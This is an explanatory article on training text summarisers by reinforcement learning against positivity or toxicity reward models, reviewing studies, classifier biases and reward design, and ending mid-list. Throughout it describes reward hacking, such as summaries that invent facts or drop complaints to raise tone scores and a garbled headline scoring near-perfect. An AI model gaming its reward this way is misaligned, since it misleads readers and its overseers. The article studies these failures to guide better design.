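# Training summarisers toward positive or non-toxic wording with learned reward models, and how it fails

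## Summarisers, reward models and the idea of steering an attribute

Automatic summarisation produces a short text that keeps the important points of a longer document or dialogue, called the *source*. Developers often want the summary to have some further property, called an *attribute*. A company that summarises customer calls may want to keep the callers' insults out of the record, and a travel site may want its review summaries to sound friendly. One way to do this is to train a second network to score any text for the attribute, and then to adjust the summariser by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The two attributes that matter most here are positivity and non-toxicity, meaning the absence of insults, threats and hateful language. The method is delicate because a summariser can raise its attribute score by describing the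 source wrongly.

### The parts of the method

A summariser might be given this invented hotel review: "The room was spotless and the staff were kind. The heating failed on both nights, and the manager refused to refund us." An *extractive* summariser copies parts of the review, perhaps only the second sentence. An *abstractive* summariser composes new wording, such as "Clean room and friendly staff, but no heating for two nights and no refund." When steered toward a different tone, an extractive summariser can change its output only by choosing which sentences to keep, while an abstractive one can also soften a word, drop a qualification or invent a fact.

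Modern abstractive summarisers begin as language models, networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues that training on sources paired with human-written summaries, which makes the human's wording more probable. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this step does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym.

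A *reward model* is a trained network that outputs one number for a text. If it is trained on human judgements of which of two summaries of the same source is better, the number is a *quality reward*, and the network receives both the source and the summary. An *attribute reward* measures a single property. The simplest kind is the output of a ready-made classifier, such as the probability that a text is positive or that it contains no toxic language. This classifier receives only the summary, so its output cannot reflect facts that appear only in the source, such as a hotel review's complaint that the heating failed.

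During reinforcement learning, the summariser is called the *policy*. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters toward higher-scoring output. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Without a restraint, the policy can drift into strange text, so developers keep a frozen copy of the summariser from before this training, the *reference model*, and subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward. The penalty compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to a summary. It is large if, for example, the policy has become likely to write "A wonderful, wonderful stay!" for a review and the reference model would almost never have done so. A weight, β, sets how much the penalty counts.

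Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. The penalty doesn't check summaries against the source, so any protection it gives to factual accuracy is indirect and depends on how accurate the reference model was.

### From counting shared words to learned scores

The usual early reward for neural summarisers was ROUGE, a family of measures that count how many words or word sequences from a human-written summary reappear in the machine's. If the fourteen-word abstractive summary above is the human-written one, a fair paraphrase such as "The guest praised the cleanliness and the service, froze throughout the stay and never got the money back" shares only two of its words, both "and". A summary that gets both of the guest's complaints wrong, "Clean room and friendly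 staff, heating for two nights and a refund", shares eleven.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summariser to increase its ROUGE score because one source has many acceptable summaries, and supervised training treats every departure from the single human version as an error. Their method produced two summaries of each article, one by random sampling and one by always taking the most probable next word. It then raised the probability of the sampled summary if that summary had the higher ROUGE score. On a standard set of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, ROUGE-1, the single-word version, rose from 38.30 to 41.16. The summaries with the highest ROUGE-1 were also the team's least readable. Mixing the supervised objective back in lowered ROUGE-1 to 39.87 but made the summaries more readable.

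Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) explained part of the trouble in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. Averaged over many documents, ROUGE ranks summarisation systems in roughly the same order as people do. But reinforcement learning needs a measure that can distinguish good from mediocre summaries of the same document, and ROUGE does this poorly. On 500 news articles with five summaries each, the rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and human ratings was 0.29, and only 39% of the summaries rated good by ROUGE-1 were also rated good by people. The team then trained a reward model on those 2,500 rated summaries, with only the source and the summary as inputs. People preferred the output of summarisers trained with this reward to that of summarisers trained with ROUGE.

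In the same year Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to a much larger pre-trained language model. They asked labellers to pick the best of four outputs instead of rating each one, since people found it hard to give consistent absolute scores. The team called the summarisers trained on 60,000 such labels "smart copiers" because they copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries. The researchers took this as a warning about the labels, because labellers can check accuracy quickly by looking for copied text.

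Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising the labellers more closely and collecting data in large batches, for a total of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Most later work on steering adopts their sequence of supervised fine-tuning, a reward model trained on comparisons, and PPO with a KL penalty. Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021) still used ROUGE as a reward in *RewardsOfSum*, optimising it on nine datasets, and argued that the reward should match the evaluation measure.

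A reward for overall quality does not target particular attributes. OpenAI, where the Stiennon team worked, noted that the team's models could write biased or offensive summaries because the Reddit posts in the training data had been only lightly moderated. Researchers had already used rewards for single properties. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) combined ROUGE with the output of an entailment classifier, so that a summary received a higher reward if it followed logically from the human-written one.

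Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, went further and rewarded sensationalism, an attribute unrelated to accuracy, in headlines for Chinese news. They trained a scorer, whose only input was the headline, on real headlines that had drawn many comments and on headlines written by an ordinary summariser. On 100 headlines with human labels, the scorer was right 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After reinforcement learning against this scorer, one headline about wearable devices trailed off into "this message message pity introduction", and the scorer gave it 0.99996 out of 1. The team got usable headlines only after rebalancing the training toward imitation of real ones. This is an early, small example of how strong optimisation can reduce quality.

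### What changes when the text has a source

In experiments separate from their summarisation work, Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to write cheerful text. The model continued a short excerpt from a novel for about a sentence, and labellers chose the continuations that were most "positive and happy". Five thousand comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations judges preferred to the original model's in 88% of cases. Judges also preferred them in 77% of cases to continuations from a model trained directly against a classifier of product reviews.

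In one excerpt, three frightened people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. In the original model's continuation, one of them asks to speak to the officer. In a continuation from the trained model, the constable stands up and smiles, obviously pleased to see them; in another, his eyes twinkle as he listens. Training improved the mood by changing what happens, which is unobjectionable because there was never a fact about how the constable behaved.

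Doing the same to the hotel review produces "heating for two nights and a refund". A tone classifier would very likely score that above the accurate summary, even though it would misinform readers. There is still room to steer the choice of words and the order and emphasis of the points, and to leave out abuse that carries no information. But the source determines most of what the summary may assert, including much that is unwelcome, and a reward computed from the summary alone can rise as much when a complaint is deleted as when it is phrased more gently.

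The KL penalty also serves a different purpose in the two settings. Ziegler and colleagues describe it as part of the definition of the story task, because people judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. That is enough for a story, but a summary can be coherent and on topic and still be false, as the hotel summary is.

The summarisation experiments in the same paper suggest how much accuracy can depend on freedom of wording. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset by hand. The models that mostly copied were accurate in 26 of 30 cases on Reddit and 29 of 30 on news. A version that started from supervised fine-tuning, and paraphrased far more, was accurate in 11 and 20. These were 2019 models built on GPT-2, so the figures are out of date. The reward was for general quality rather than tone, and labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy. An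 attribute reward adds pressure to reword and doesn't include the instruction to penalise inaccuracy.

### Where the evidence comes from

Few studies train a summariser directly to raise a positivity or non-toxicity score. *Controllable Text Summarization* (Urlana, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) surveys 61 papers on summaries with controlled properties and sorts the properties into ten classes. Tone falls under "style", together with readability, humour and clickbait, and the rewards described for style concern formality and reading level. More recent work mostly targets other properties. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses a reward for hitting a target length, after early trials produced summaries up to five times that length. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) trains models to favour one dimension of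 summary quality over another. Results on length carry over poorly to tone, because a summary can hit a length target without misstating anything, whereas the tone of a fair summary depends partly on the events it describes.

*Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* (Lei, Song and colleagues, 2024) is the closest work in summarisation, but it trains summarisers to match the sentiment of the source rather than to be positive. Lei, Song and colleagues found that existing summarisers of Amazon reviews exaggerated the majority view, which was usually favourable, and dropped the minority's complaints. Their reward is the negative of the distance between the sentiment scores of the summary and the source, so it falls when a summary is either more positive or more negative than its source. They also added rewards for similar content and fluency. Training reduced the typical gap between the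 two scores (root mean squared error, on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.215 to 0.182, close to the 0.179 of human-written summaries, while ROUGE-1 fell from 29.2 to 28.4. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can change the sentiment of a summary with little loss of word overlap. It doesn't show what happens when the target is maximum positivity, where the source's sentiment no longer limits how positive the summary should be.

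Other studies measure tone in summaries without rewarding it. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, trained summarisers on a general quality reward and report that the summaries were more neutral than their sources in all eight languages tested, and more so at higher β. If that holds, summarisers change the tone of a text even when nobody steers them to. Only the direction of the effect is safe to take from this preprint, because its tables report sentiment on inconsistent scales. Its explanation, that the KL penalty suppresses emotional words, is also puzzling, because a higher β keeps the policy closer to the supervised model, whose drift toward neutrality the paper rates as low. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) scores summaries for both sentiment and toxicity, but it changes these attributes with steering vectors, which shift a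 model's internal activations as it writes, rather than with reinforcement learning.

There is more evidence from outside summarisation, but it is less relevant. *Positive Text Reframing under Multi-strategy Optimization* (2024) comes closest, because its task is to rewrite gloomy text positively while keeping the meaning, and it combines a sentiment reward with one for overlap in wording. Most work on toxicity concerns free continuation of prompts. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) finds that methods based on reinforcement learning generally reach the lowest toxicity among those it compares. This supports using learned rewards to lower toxicity, but it cannot show whether they preserve facts, because the continuations had none to preserve. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) covers sentiment control and summarisation in separate experiments,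 and the reward for its summariser is a preference score or ROUGE.

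## Deciding what a positive or non-toxic summary should be

A developer who wants positive summaries first has to decide how far the source should limit them. Let s(x) be the tone score of a source x, and s(y) that of its summary y. Under *maximum positivity*, the best summary has the highest s(y), whatever x contains. Under *supported positivity*, the best summary has the highest s(y) among those with both *faithfulness* (the source supports everything in the summary) and *coverage* (the summary contains the source's important content). Under *preserved tone*, the best summary has the smallest gap |s(y) − s(x)|.

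### Three targets, two sources

The three targets lead to different summaries when the source is sad or mixed. The sad source here is an invented news item: "Fire destroyed the Harbour Street bakery on Sunday. Nobody was hurt. The owners had no insurance and will not reopen." The mixed source is a real review of a Samsung tablet, printed in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025). The reviewer finds the tablet fun, light and attractive and loves the apps, but complains that 8 GB of storage is too little, the connection sometimes fails and the battery drains fast. The reviewer is returning the tablet. The summaries below are invented.

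| Target | Bakery fire | Tablet review |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum positivity | "The Harbour Street bakery is making a fresh start!" | "A fun, light, attractive tablet with lots of great apps." |
| Supported positivity | "Nobody was hurt in Sunday's fire at the Harbour Street bakery, whose uninsured owners will not reopen." | "A fun, light tablet with lots of apps, though the buyer is returning it for lack of storage." |
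| Preserved tone | "Fire destroyed the Harbour Street bakery on Sunday. The uninsured owners will not reopen. Nobody was hurt." | "The buyer liked the apps and the look but is returning the tablet over its storage, battery and connection." |

The summariser has to invent something to make the fire sound cheerful, but the review supports every word of the cheerful tablet summary. That summary misleads only because it leaves out the return, so supported positivity needs the coverage condition as well as faithfulness. Somebody also has to decide which content is important. A shopper needs to know that the buyer sent the tablet back, but can probably do without the complaint about the manual.

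Preserving the review's tone is not a safe target by itself either. A summary that praised the tablet's battery and complained about its apps could match the review's tone exactly, even if it misreported what the review said. Lei and colleagues used a polarity reward, which is a version of this target, and added a separate reward for similar content.

Using a tone classifier as the only reward trains the summariser to be as positive as possible, even if everyone on the project wanted it to be only as positive as the source text supports.

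Supported positivity also has a drawback, because it deliberately slants the summary. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, call a summary *framed* if it presents an article through an identifiable interpretive lens, for instance by selective emphasis or evaluative wording. The bakery summary that opens with "Nobody was hurt" is arguably framed, although every statement in it is true. A travel site may reasonably want a positive slant, but it is harder to defend in news. Alessa and colleagues think a summary of a news interview should be neither more positive nor more negative than the interview.

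### Tone shifts before any steering

Studies published in 2025 suggest that ordinary summarisers often fail to keep the tone of the source text, so preserving tone may require training. These studies all used language models that developers have since replaced.

Alessa and colleagues had four models summarise 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and each summary positive, neutral or negative. On average, the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases. For reviews, the rate was 14.5% to 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models, and 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, a small model. Reversals between positive and negative were rare, at no more than 2.2% in either direction for any model. The most common change on reviews was from positive to neutral. On interviews, the models changed 7.3% to 8.6% of all items from neutral to negative,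 and 8.9% to 13.1% from negative to neutral.

Some of this is probably noise from the labelling model. When the researchers tested it on 500 reviews, its labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on source and summary were independent, the labels would differ in about 15% of pairs even if the tone never changed, which is about the rate for the three better models on reviews. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a review that the labeller mislabels will often produce a summary that it also mislabels. Still, the review results for those three models are weak evidence of a real shift. The interview rates are higher, at 21.9% to 26.2%, but the researchers tested the labeller only on reviews.

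Prompting models to keep the original sentiment did not reliably preserve it. On interviews, the rate for the larger Llama model fell from 21.9% to 21.0%. On reviews, the prompt cut Phi-3-mini's rate from 34.5% to 25.5% but raised the smaller Llama model's from 14.9% to 24.0%.

Pastorino and Moosavi studied framing rather than sentiment. They took 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems and had a jury of three GPT models vote on whether each was framed. An expert labelled 320 of them as a check, and agreement with the jury was substantial but far from perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.616, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers then corrected the framing rates for the jury's known errors. In one example, a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. The human-written summary reports the finding, while one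 system's summary describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal".

Large models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed more than the human writers. In political news, nearly all of the high-capacity models exceeded the human rate of about 53%, and in health and science, many larger models exceeded the human rate of 31%. Smaller models framed less, which Pastorino and Moosavi attribute partly to their summaries being too poor to convey a frame. Models fine-tuned on this dataset's human summaries framed less than their base versions, by 8 to 19 percentage points. This affects steering because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned summariser, including in how often it frames.

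The evidence on political slant is thinner. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, collected 20,344 news articles from 2019 to 2024 on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. They prompted four models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM-2) for three summaries of each article: one pro-Democratic, one pro-Republican and one neutral. Their Polarization Index is

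P = diff(Democratic, neutral) − diff(Republican, neutral),

where diff is how well a classifier can tell the two sets of summaries apart. A negative P means that the neutral summaries are harder to distinguish from the Democratic ones. P was negative on all five topics, with means from −2.05% to −3.63% and an extreme of −9.49% on guns. A default summary of one article, about hoax shooting calls to schools in New Mexico, went on to urge stricter gun laws.

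However, the index compares a model's neutral summaries with the same model's imitations of two parties, not with the articles. If a model exaggerates more when it imitates Republicans, P will be negative even if the neutral summaries are fair. Vijay and colleagues published a two-page abstract without error bars, so their result is better evidence that "neutral" summaries can lean than of how far they lean.

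If developers don't compare the starting summariser's output with its sources before adding a reward, they may mistake an existing slant for an effect of the reward.

### Abusive wording and reported abuse

A definition of a non-toxic summary has to distinguish hostility that the summary reports from hostility that it expresses. Suppose a caller demands a refund, calls the agent a useless idiot and threatens to come to the office. The summary "Useless agent refused the refund" repeats the caller's insult as its own description of the agent. "Caller insulted the agent and threatened to come to the office after she refused a refund" accurately reports the abuse, which is probably the most important thing in the record. "Caller was unhappy about a refund" is the least toxic of the three, but it omits the threat.

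Removing the first kind of wording is a sensible goal for training, but removing the second leaves out something the summary should cover. A toxicity reward that can't distinguish the two will encourage both removals. The developer also needs to decide whether the record may quote "useless idiot" or should only mention that there was an insult.

Linguists describe this as the difference between *using* a word and *mentioning* it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that even recent language models failed to make the distinction and so flagged counterspeech, meaning replies that quote hateful or false claims in order to refute them. Prompts that taught the distinction reduced the errors. Some designers of automatic judges now write this distinction into the instructions. *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes a toxicity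 policy that instructs language-model judges to weigh intent and likely effect, and not to treat direct quotes for analysis as inherently toxic.

How much the confusion matters depends on how often mentions occur. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024), the researchers suspected that it had inflated the toxicity scores of counterspeech, so they deleted block quotes from the replies and replaced common slurs with "person". The pattern of scores stayed much the same, which they attributed to the rarity of mentions. This result may not carry over to complaint calls, where the abuse is often the reason for keeping a record. Removing quotes and slurs also leaves paraphrased reports of abuse in place, and most summaries would paraphrase.

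### Labels that ignore the source and comparisons that use it

Once the target is fixed, somebody has to label examples of it. An *attribute label* is a judgement about one text, such as "this comment is toxic" or "this review is positive". These labels are easy to get, partly because many already exist. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released about 1.8 million online comments with toxicity labels in 2019, and a classifier trained on them can score hotel reviews, call records or headlines without new labelling. But the labeller never sees a source, so the bakery's "fresh start" would get the same label as a true report of a reopening.

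In a *preference comparison*, the labeller reads the source and two summaries and picks one. The instructions can spell out the target. For supported positivity, they might be to reject any summary that is false or leaves out something important and, if both pass, to pick the more positive one. A reward model that takes the source as input can then learn from these choices that "Nobody was hurt" is better than "a fresh start" for this fire, which it could not learn from any number of single-text labels.

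Labellers of summaries have to read every source, which takes time. Ziegler's labellers had no facts to check when they picked the more cheerful story continuation. The comparisons also apply only to the instruction the labellers were given, so a developer who first asks for positivity that the source supports, and later wants the source's tone preserved, has to collect new ones.

Comparisons also have weaknesses. If both summaries are false, a forced choice still favours one of them. A hurried labeller will judge tone instead of accuracy, because tone is quicker to judge. The labellers who rewarded copying in Ziegler's summarisation experiments took a similar shortcut.

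An intermediate option is to have raters label the attribute with the context in view. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) showed raters a prompt and a model's continuation, and asked whether the continuation added to the toxicity already in the prompt. The same question would work fairly well for summaries, since an accurate report of an insult adds no toxicity. It would not settle whether a summary should quote the insult, because repeating it word for word arguably adds no toxicity either.

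### Errors in toxicity labels and classifiers

Most research on toxic text has relied on one classifier, Jigsaw's Perspective API, a free online service that returns a score from 0 to 1. It closes at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the API, and several of the problems it describes would affect anyone who uses such a service as a reward.

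Jigsaw's published definition of a toxic comment is one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its labelling instructions were looser, and let annotators mark a comment as toxic for either its rudeness or its likely effect alone. Neither version fits summaries well, because they aren't comments in a discussion. Jigsaw's scoring service also read only the first 501 characters of a text, which would leave the end of a long summary unpenalised. Jigsaw also retrained the model without versioned releases, which makes it hard to compare training runs that use its scores as a reward. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic.

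The best-documented errors concern who or what a text mentions. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces such errors to two features of the training data. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear disproportionately in text labelled toxic. Annotators who don't know African-American English also often mistake it for abuse.

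These errors pass into models that developers adjust with the classifier. Xu, Pathak and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to alter GPT-2's internal state as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With a second method, stronger detoxification made the gap between the two dialects far wider.

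Welbl and colleagues found that the Perspective toxicity classifier becomes less informative as detoxification succeeds. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text after removing every document that Perspective scored above 0.05, and they also tested filters applied during text generation. Human raters agreed that these methods reduced toxicity. But after the strongest interventions, most of the outputs that Perspective still rated as likely toxic were false alarms. Of the filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Once most of the real abuse is gone, further training against the same score mainly removes whatever triggers the false alarms.

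Perspective's scores also differed from human judgement when comparing dialects. With tweets as prompts, Perspective rated at least one of the filtered model's continuations toxic for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% in White-Aligned English. Human raters found about the same low level of toxicity in both. Human labels are an imperfect standard, though, as agreement among these raters was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

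Newer tests suggest that commercial classifiers still had these faults, at least in the versions tested. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. All of them missed hate expressed in coded language, and all wrongly flagged counterspeech, slurs that a group has reclaimed, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest. *Optimus* (2025) reports average F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, of 74.5% for OpenAI's service and 70% for Perspective. These scores may not be typical, because they come from the paper's own test sets and the paper proposes a defence against imperfect classifiers.

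None of these tests used summaries, but the classifiers' errors could matter there too. If a guest writes that a hotel turned her and her wife away because they are lesbians, a summariser trained against such a classifier could raise its score by writing that the hotel "turned two guests away", which is true but leaves out the complaint of discrimination. Positivity rewards carry a related risk, since Xu, Pathak and colleagues warn that sentiment datasets are also often biased against certain racial groups.

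### A toxicity reward designed around identity terms

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tried to build a reward with fewer of these false alarms. They fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained network for reading text, on Jigsaw's comments with six tasks at once. The first two were to decide whether a comment is toxic and to name the type of toxicity. The other four were to recognise mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation. Only the output of the first task served as the reward. They hoped that a network that has to represent identity separately would be less likely to label a comment toxic because it mentions an identity.

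For the main task, they counted a comment as toxic if at least half its raters did, and as non-toxic only if none did. This left 144,334 toxic and 1,264,764 non-toxic comments, and excluded nearly 400,000 that only a minority of raters had called toxic. Comments that quote or report abuse were plausibly among those excluded, which would have left the classifier fewer such examples to learn from.

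The extra tasks helped overall. They raised precision (the share of flagged comments that are toxic) from 0.83 to 0.89 and recall (the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags) from 0.71 to 0.90, compared with a network trained only to detect toxicity. The researchers then used PPO with a KL penalty to train a small GPT-2 model to continue sentences from the web. Training cut the chance that at least one of 20 continuations was toxic from 70% to 4% for toxic prompts and from 23% to 0.5% for harmless ones. For prompts about people of different genders, races and religions, it fell from between 37% and 52% to between about 2% and 3%.

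These large reductions don't establish that the reward treats identity terms fairly. Faal and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for each group, and a model can lower its toxicity on such prompts by avoiding the group altogether. Perplexity stayed close to the original model's for most groups but rose from 71 to 95 on prompts about religion, which may be a sign of this avoidance. The toxicity scores also come from Perspective, a Jigsaw product, and the reward's training labels came from another Jigsaw product.

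The task was free continuation, so the model could change the subject without making an error. Given the opening "I am 99 percent sure it was someone being", the original model continued with an insult and an accusation of child abuse, while the trained model wrote about an adviser guiding a team. In a summary of a complaint, that substitution would be a fabrication, and this reward could not penalise it. Faal and colleagues say their next step is a reward model built from human preferences.

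## Training the reward model and testing it before use

Reward models trained on preference comparisons differ from those trained on attribute labels, but both are networks that output a score for a summary. The developer needs to know what raises that score before using reinforcement learning to increase it.

### From comparisons to a score

Stiennon and colleagues start from the supervised summariser, which can already process a source and a summary together. They add a final layer with random initial weights that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for source x and summary y. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the *pairwise loss*:

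loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. When z is the first summary's score minus the second's, σ(z) is the model's estimate of the chance that a person would pick the first summary.

In the bakery fire example from the previous section, a labeller prefers "Nobody was hurt in Sunday's fire at the Harbour Street bakery, whose uninsured owners will not reopen" to "The Harbour Street bakery is making a fresh start!" If the untrained network scores them 0.3 and 0.8, the gap is −0.5, the estimated probability of the labeller's choice is 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises the preferred summary's score and lowers the other's, with a strength equal to one minus that probability, here 0.62. If the scores later reach 1.4 and −0.6, the gap is 2, the probability is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. The strength is then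 0.12, so pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further influence on training.

The loss depends only on the gap between two summaries' scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shift the finished model's scores so that the human-written summaries average zero. If those averaged 0.9 before the shift, the two bakery summaries would end up at 0.5 and −1.5. The shift leaves the gaps unchanged, so a lead of 0.5 still corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 that a person would prefer the higher-scoring summary. But the loss never compares summaries of different sources, so a bakery fire summary that scores 0.5 is not necessarily better than a tablet review summary that scores 0.2.

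A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on its labels. Stiennon's labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. A majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. Dropping the low-confidence labels made the reward model worse. Accuracy also depended on the random starting point, so the team trained 3 to 10 copies with different seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons.

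Their labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the source, a step that would be useful for judging tone. A labeller who has read only "A fun, light, attractive tablet with lots of great apps" will probably write that the buyer was happy with it, and will then learn from the review that the buyer is returning it.

### From labels to a score

An attribute classifier applies σ to the score of one text instead of to a gap between two. Its raw score, the *logit*, is the logarithm of the odds that the text has the attribute. A logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 means 0.88. (Many classifiers have two outputs, one per class, and the logit is then the difference between them. Using one output alone as the reward is a different choice, because it can rise without any change in the probability.)

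Borrowing a classifier avoids the need to label data, but it will usually have been trained on reviews or online comments and may have picked up biases from them. The alternatives are to train one on labelled summaries or to prompt a general language model for a judgement. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) provides some evidence for training one, though it tested attribution, not tone. Several language models were asked whether 7,793 news summaries were attributable to their articles. A classifier trained for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, while no prompted model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, exceeded 0.50. However, the classifier had the advantage of training on judgements from the same dataset. Gehrmann considers it unclear whether prompted models have caught up, and newer ones may do better. Prompting is still a reasonable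 fallback where no suitable training data exists, since it did better than a strong general-purpose entailment classifier.

The developer must then choose the probability or the logit as the reward. Both rank any two texts identically, but they differ in how much the reward rises when a text improves. The table shows how the rewards change when a summary's logit for "non-toxic" rises by 2 from different starting points. The last column is for a third option, the logarithm of the probability.

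| Change in logit | Gain if the reward is the logit | Gain if it is the probability | Gain if it is the log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 (clearly toxic) | 2 | 0.10 | 1.89 |
| −1 to 1 (borderline) | 2 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 2 to 4 (probably acceptable) | 2 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 4 to 6 (clearly acceptable) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 6 to 8 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The classifier gives a summary with a logit of 4 a 98% chance of being non-toxic. Raising the logit to 8 adds less than 0.02 to that probability. If the increase requires odd wording that the policy makes 22,000 times as probable as the reference model does, the KL penalty on that summary is about 0.5 with β at 0.05, the value in Stiennon's main runs. The penalty far exceeds the gain in probability, so training on the probability discourages the wording. Training on the logit encourages it, because the reward rises by 4, for a net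 gain of 3.5.

For non-toxicity, the probability seems a better default reward than the logit because it is bounded, and a summary already free of abuse doesn't become more useful as its score rises. The same applies to positivity if the aim is a pleasant tone rather than the most enthusiastic one possible. The logit is more informative at the low end of the scale, where the probability barely differs between a vile summary and a slightly less vile one. The log-probability keeps most of that advantage and still levels off once the text is acceptable.

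Bounding the reward removes the incentive to go beyond the ceiling, but a policy can still get there with bad text, as the garbled clickbait headline that scored 0.99996 shows. Preference rewards have no ceiling by default, because Stiennon and colleagues use r(x, y) directly as the reward.

### What the reward model reads

If a classifier reads only the summary, a phrase that raises the score of one summary, such as "a wonderful stay", will raise the score of almost any other, whatever the source review says.

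Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, show what happens in general text generation when a reward ignores the input. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with PPO on simple hand-written rewards and tracked the scores of a separate, much larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. Rewards for length and for avoiding repetition, which ignored the user's question, often encouraged irrelevant content, and the larger model's scores eventually fell. When the researchers multiplied the reward by a measure of how closely the answer matched the question, those scores rose much more reliably.

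However, checking relevance is not enough for summaries. "Heating for two nights and a refund" is closely related to the hotel review but wrong on both points. A reward model for summaries has to detect whether the source supports a statement, so it must be trained on sources and summaries together. Adding the source to the input of an existing toxicity classifier won't work, because the classifier would also score the caller's abuse in the source, which the summariser cannot change.

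A reward model that receives the source may still make little use of it. If the more cheerful summary wins most comparisons in the training data, cheerfulness alone predicts most of the labels. Word overlap is another shortcut, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes it among five style biases in reward models. For example, "The manager was kind and the heating was spotless" takes nearly all its words from the hotel review but gets both facts wrong. A policy can also exploit a reward model's inability to check claims about parts of the source missing from its input. Stiennon's models, for instance, cut off sources that exceeded a fixed length.

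Even the format of the input can change a reward model's scores a great deal. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on a set of ethical judgements in two formats. Accuracy was 42% to 59% when each item was presented as the answer to a fixed yes/no question, and 69% to 79% when it came with an instruction that matched the task. A summarisation reward model should therefore receive its source and summary in the same format during testing and reinforcement learning as in training.

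### What Stiennon's team tested

The most thorough published tests of a summarisation reward model are still a good guide, although the models date from 2020 and the reward was for general quality. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of their comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. At those rates, roughly tripling the number of comparisons gives the same benefit as doubling the model's size.

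Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show which features a model relies on, so the team also built pairs with a known difference. The results below are for the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model.

- When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.
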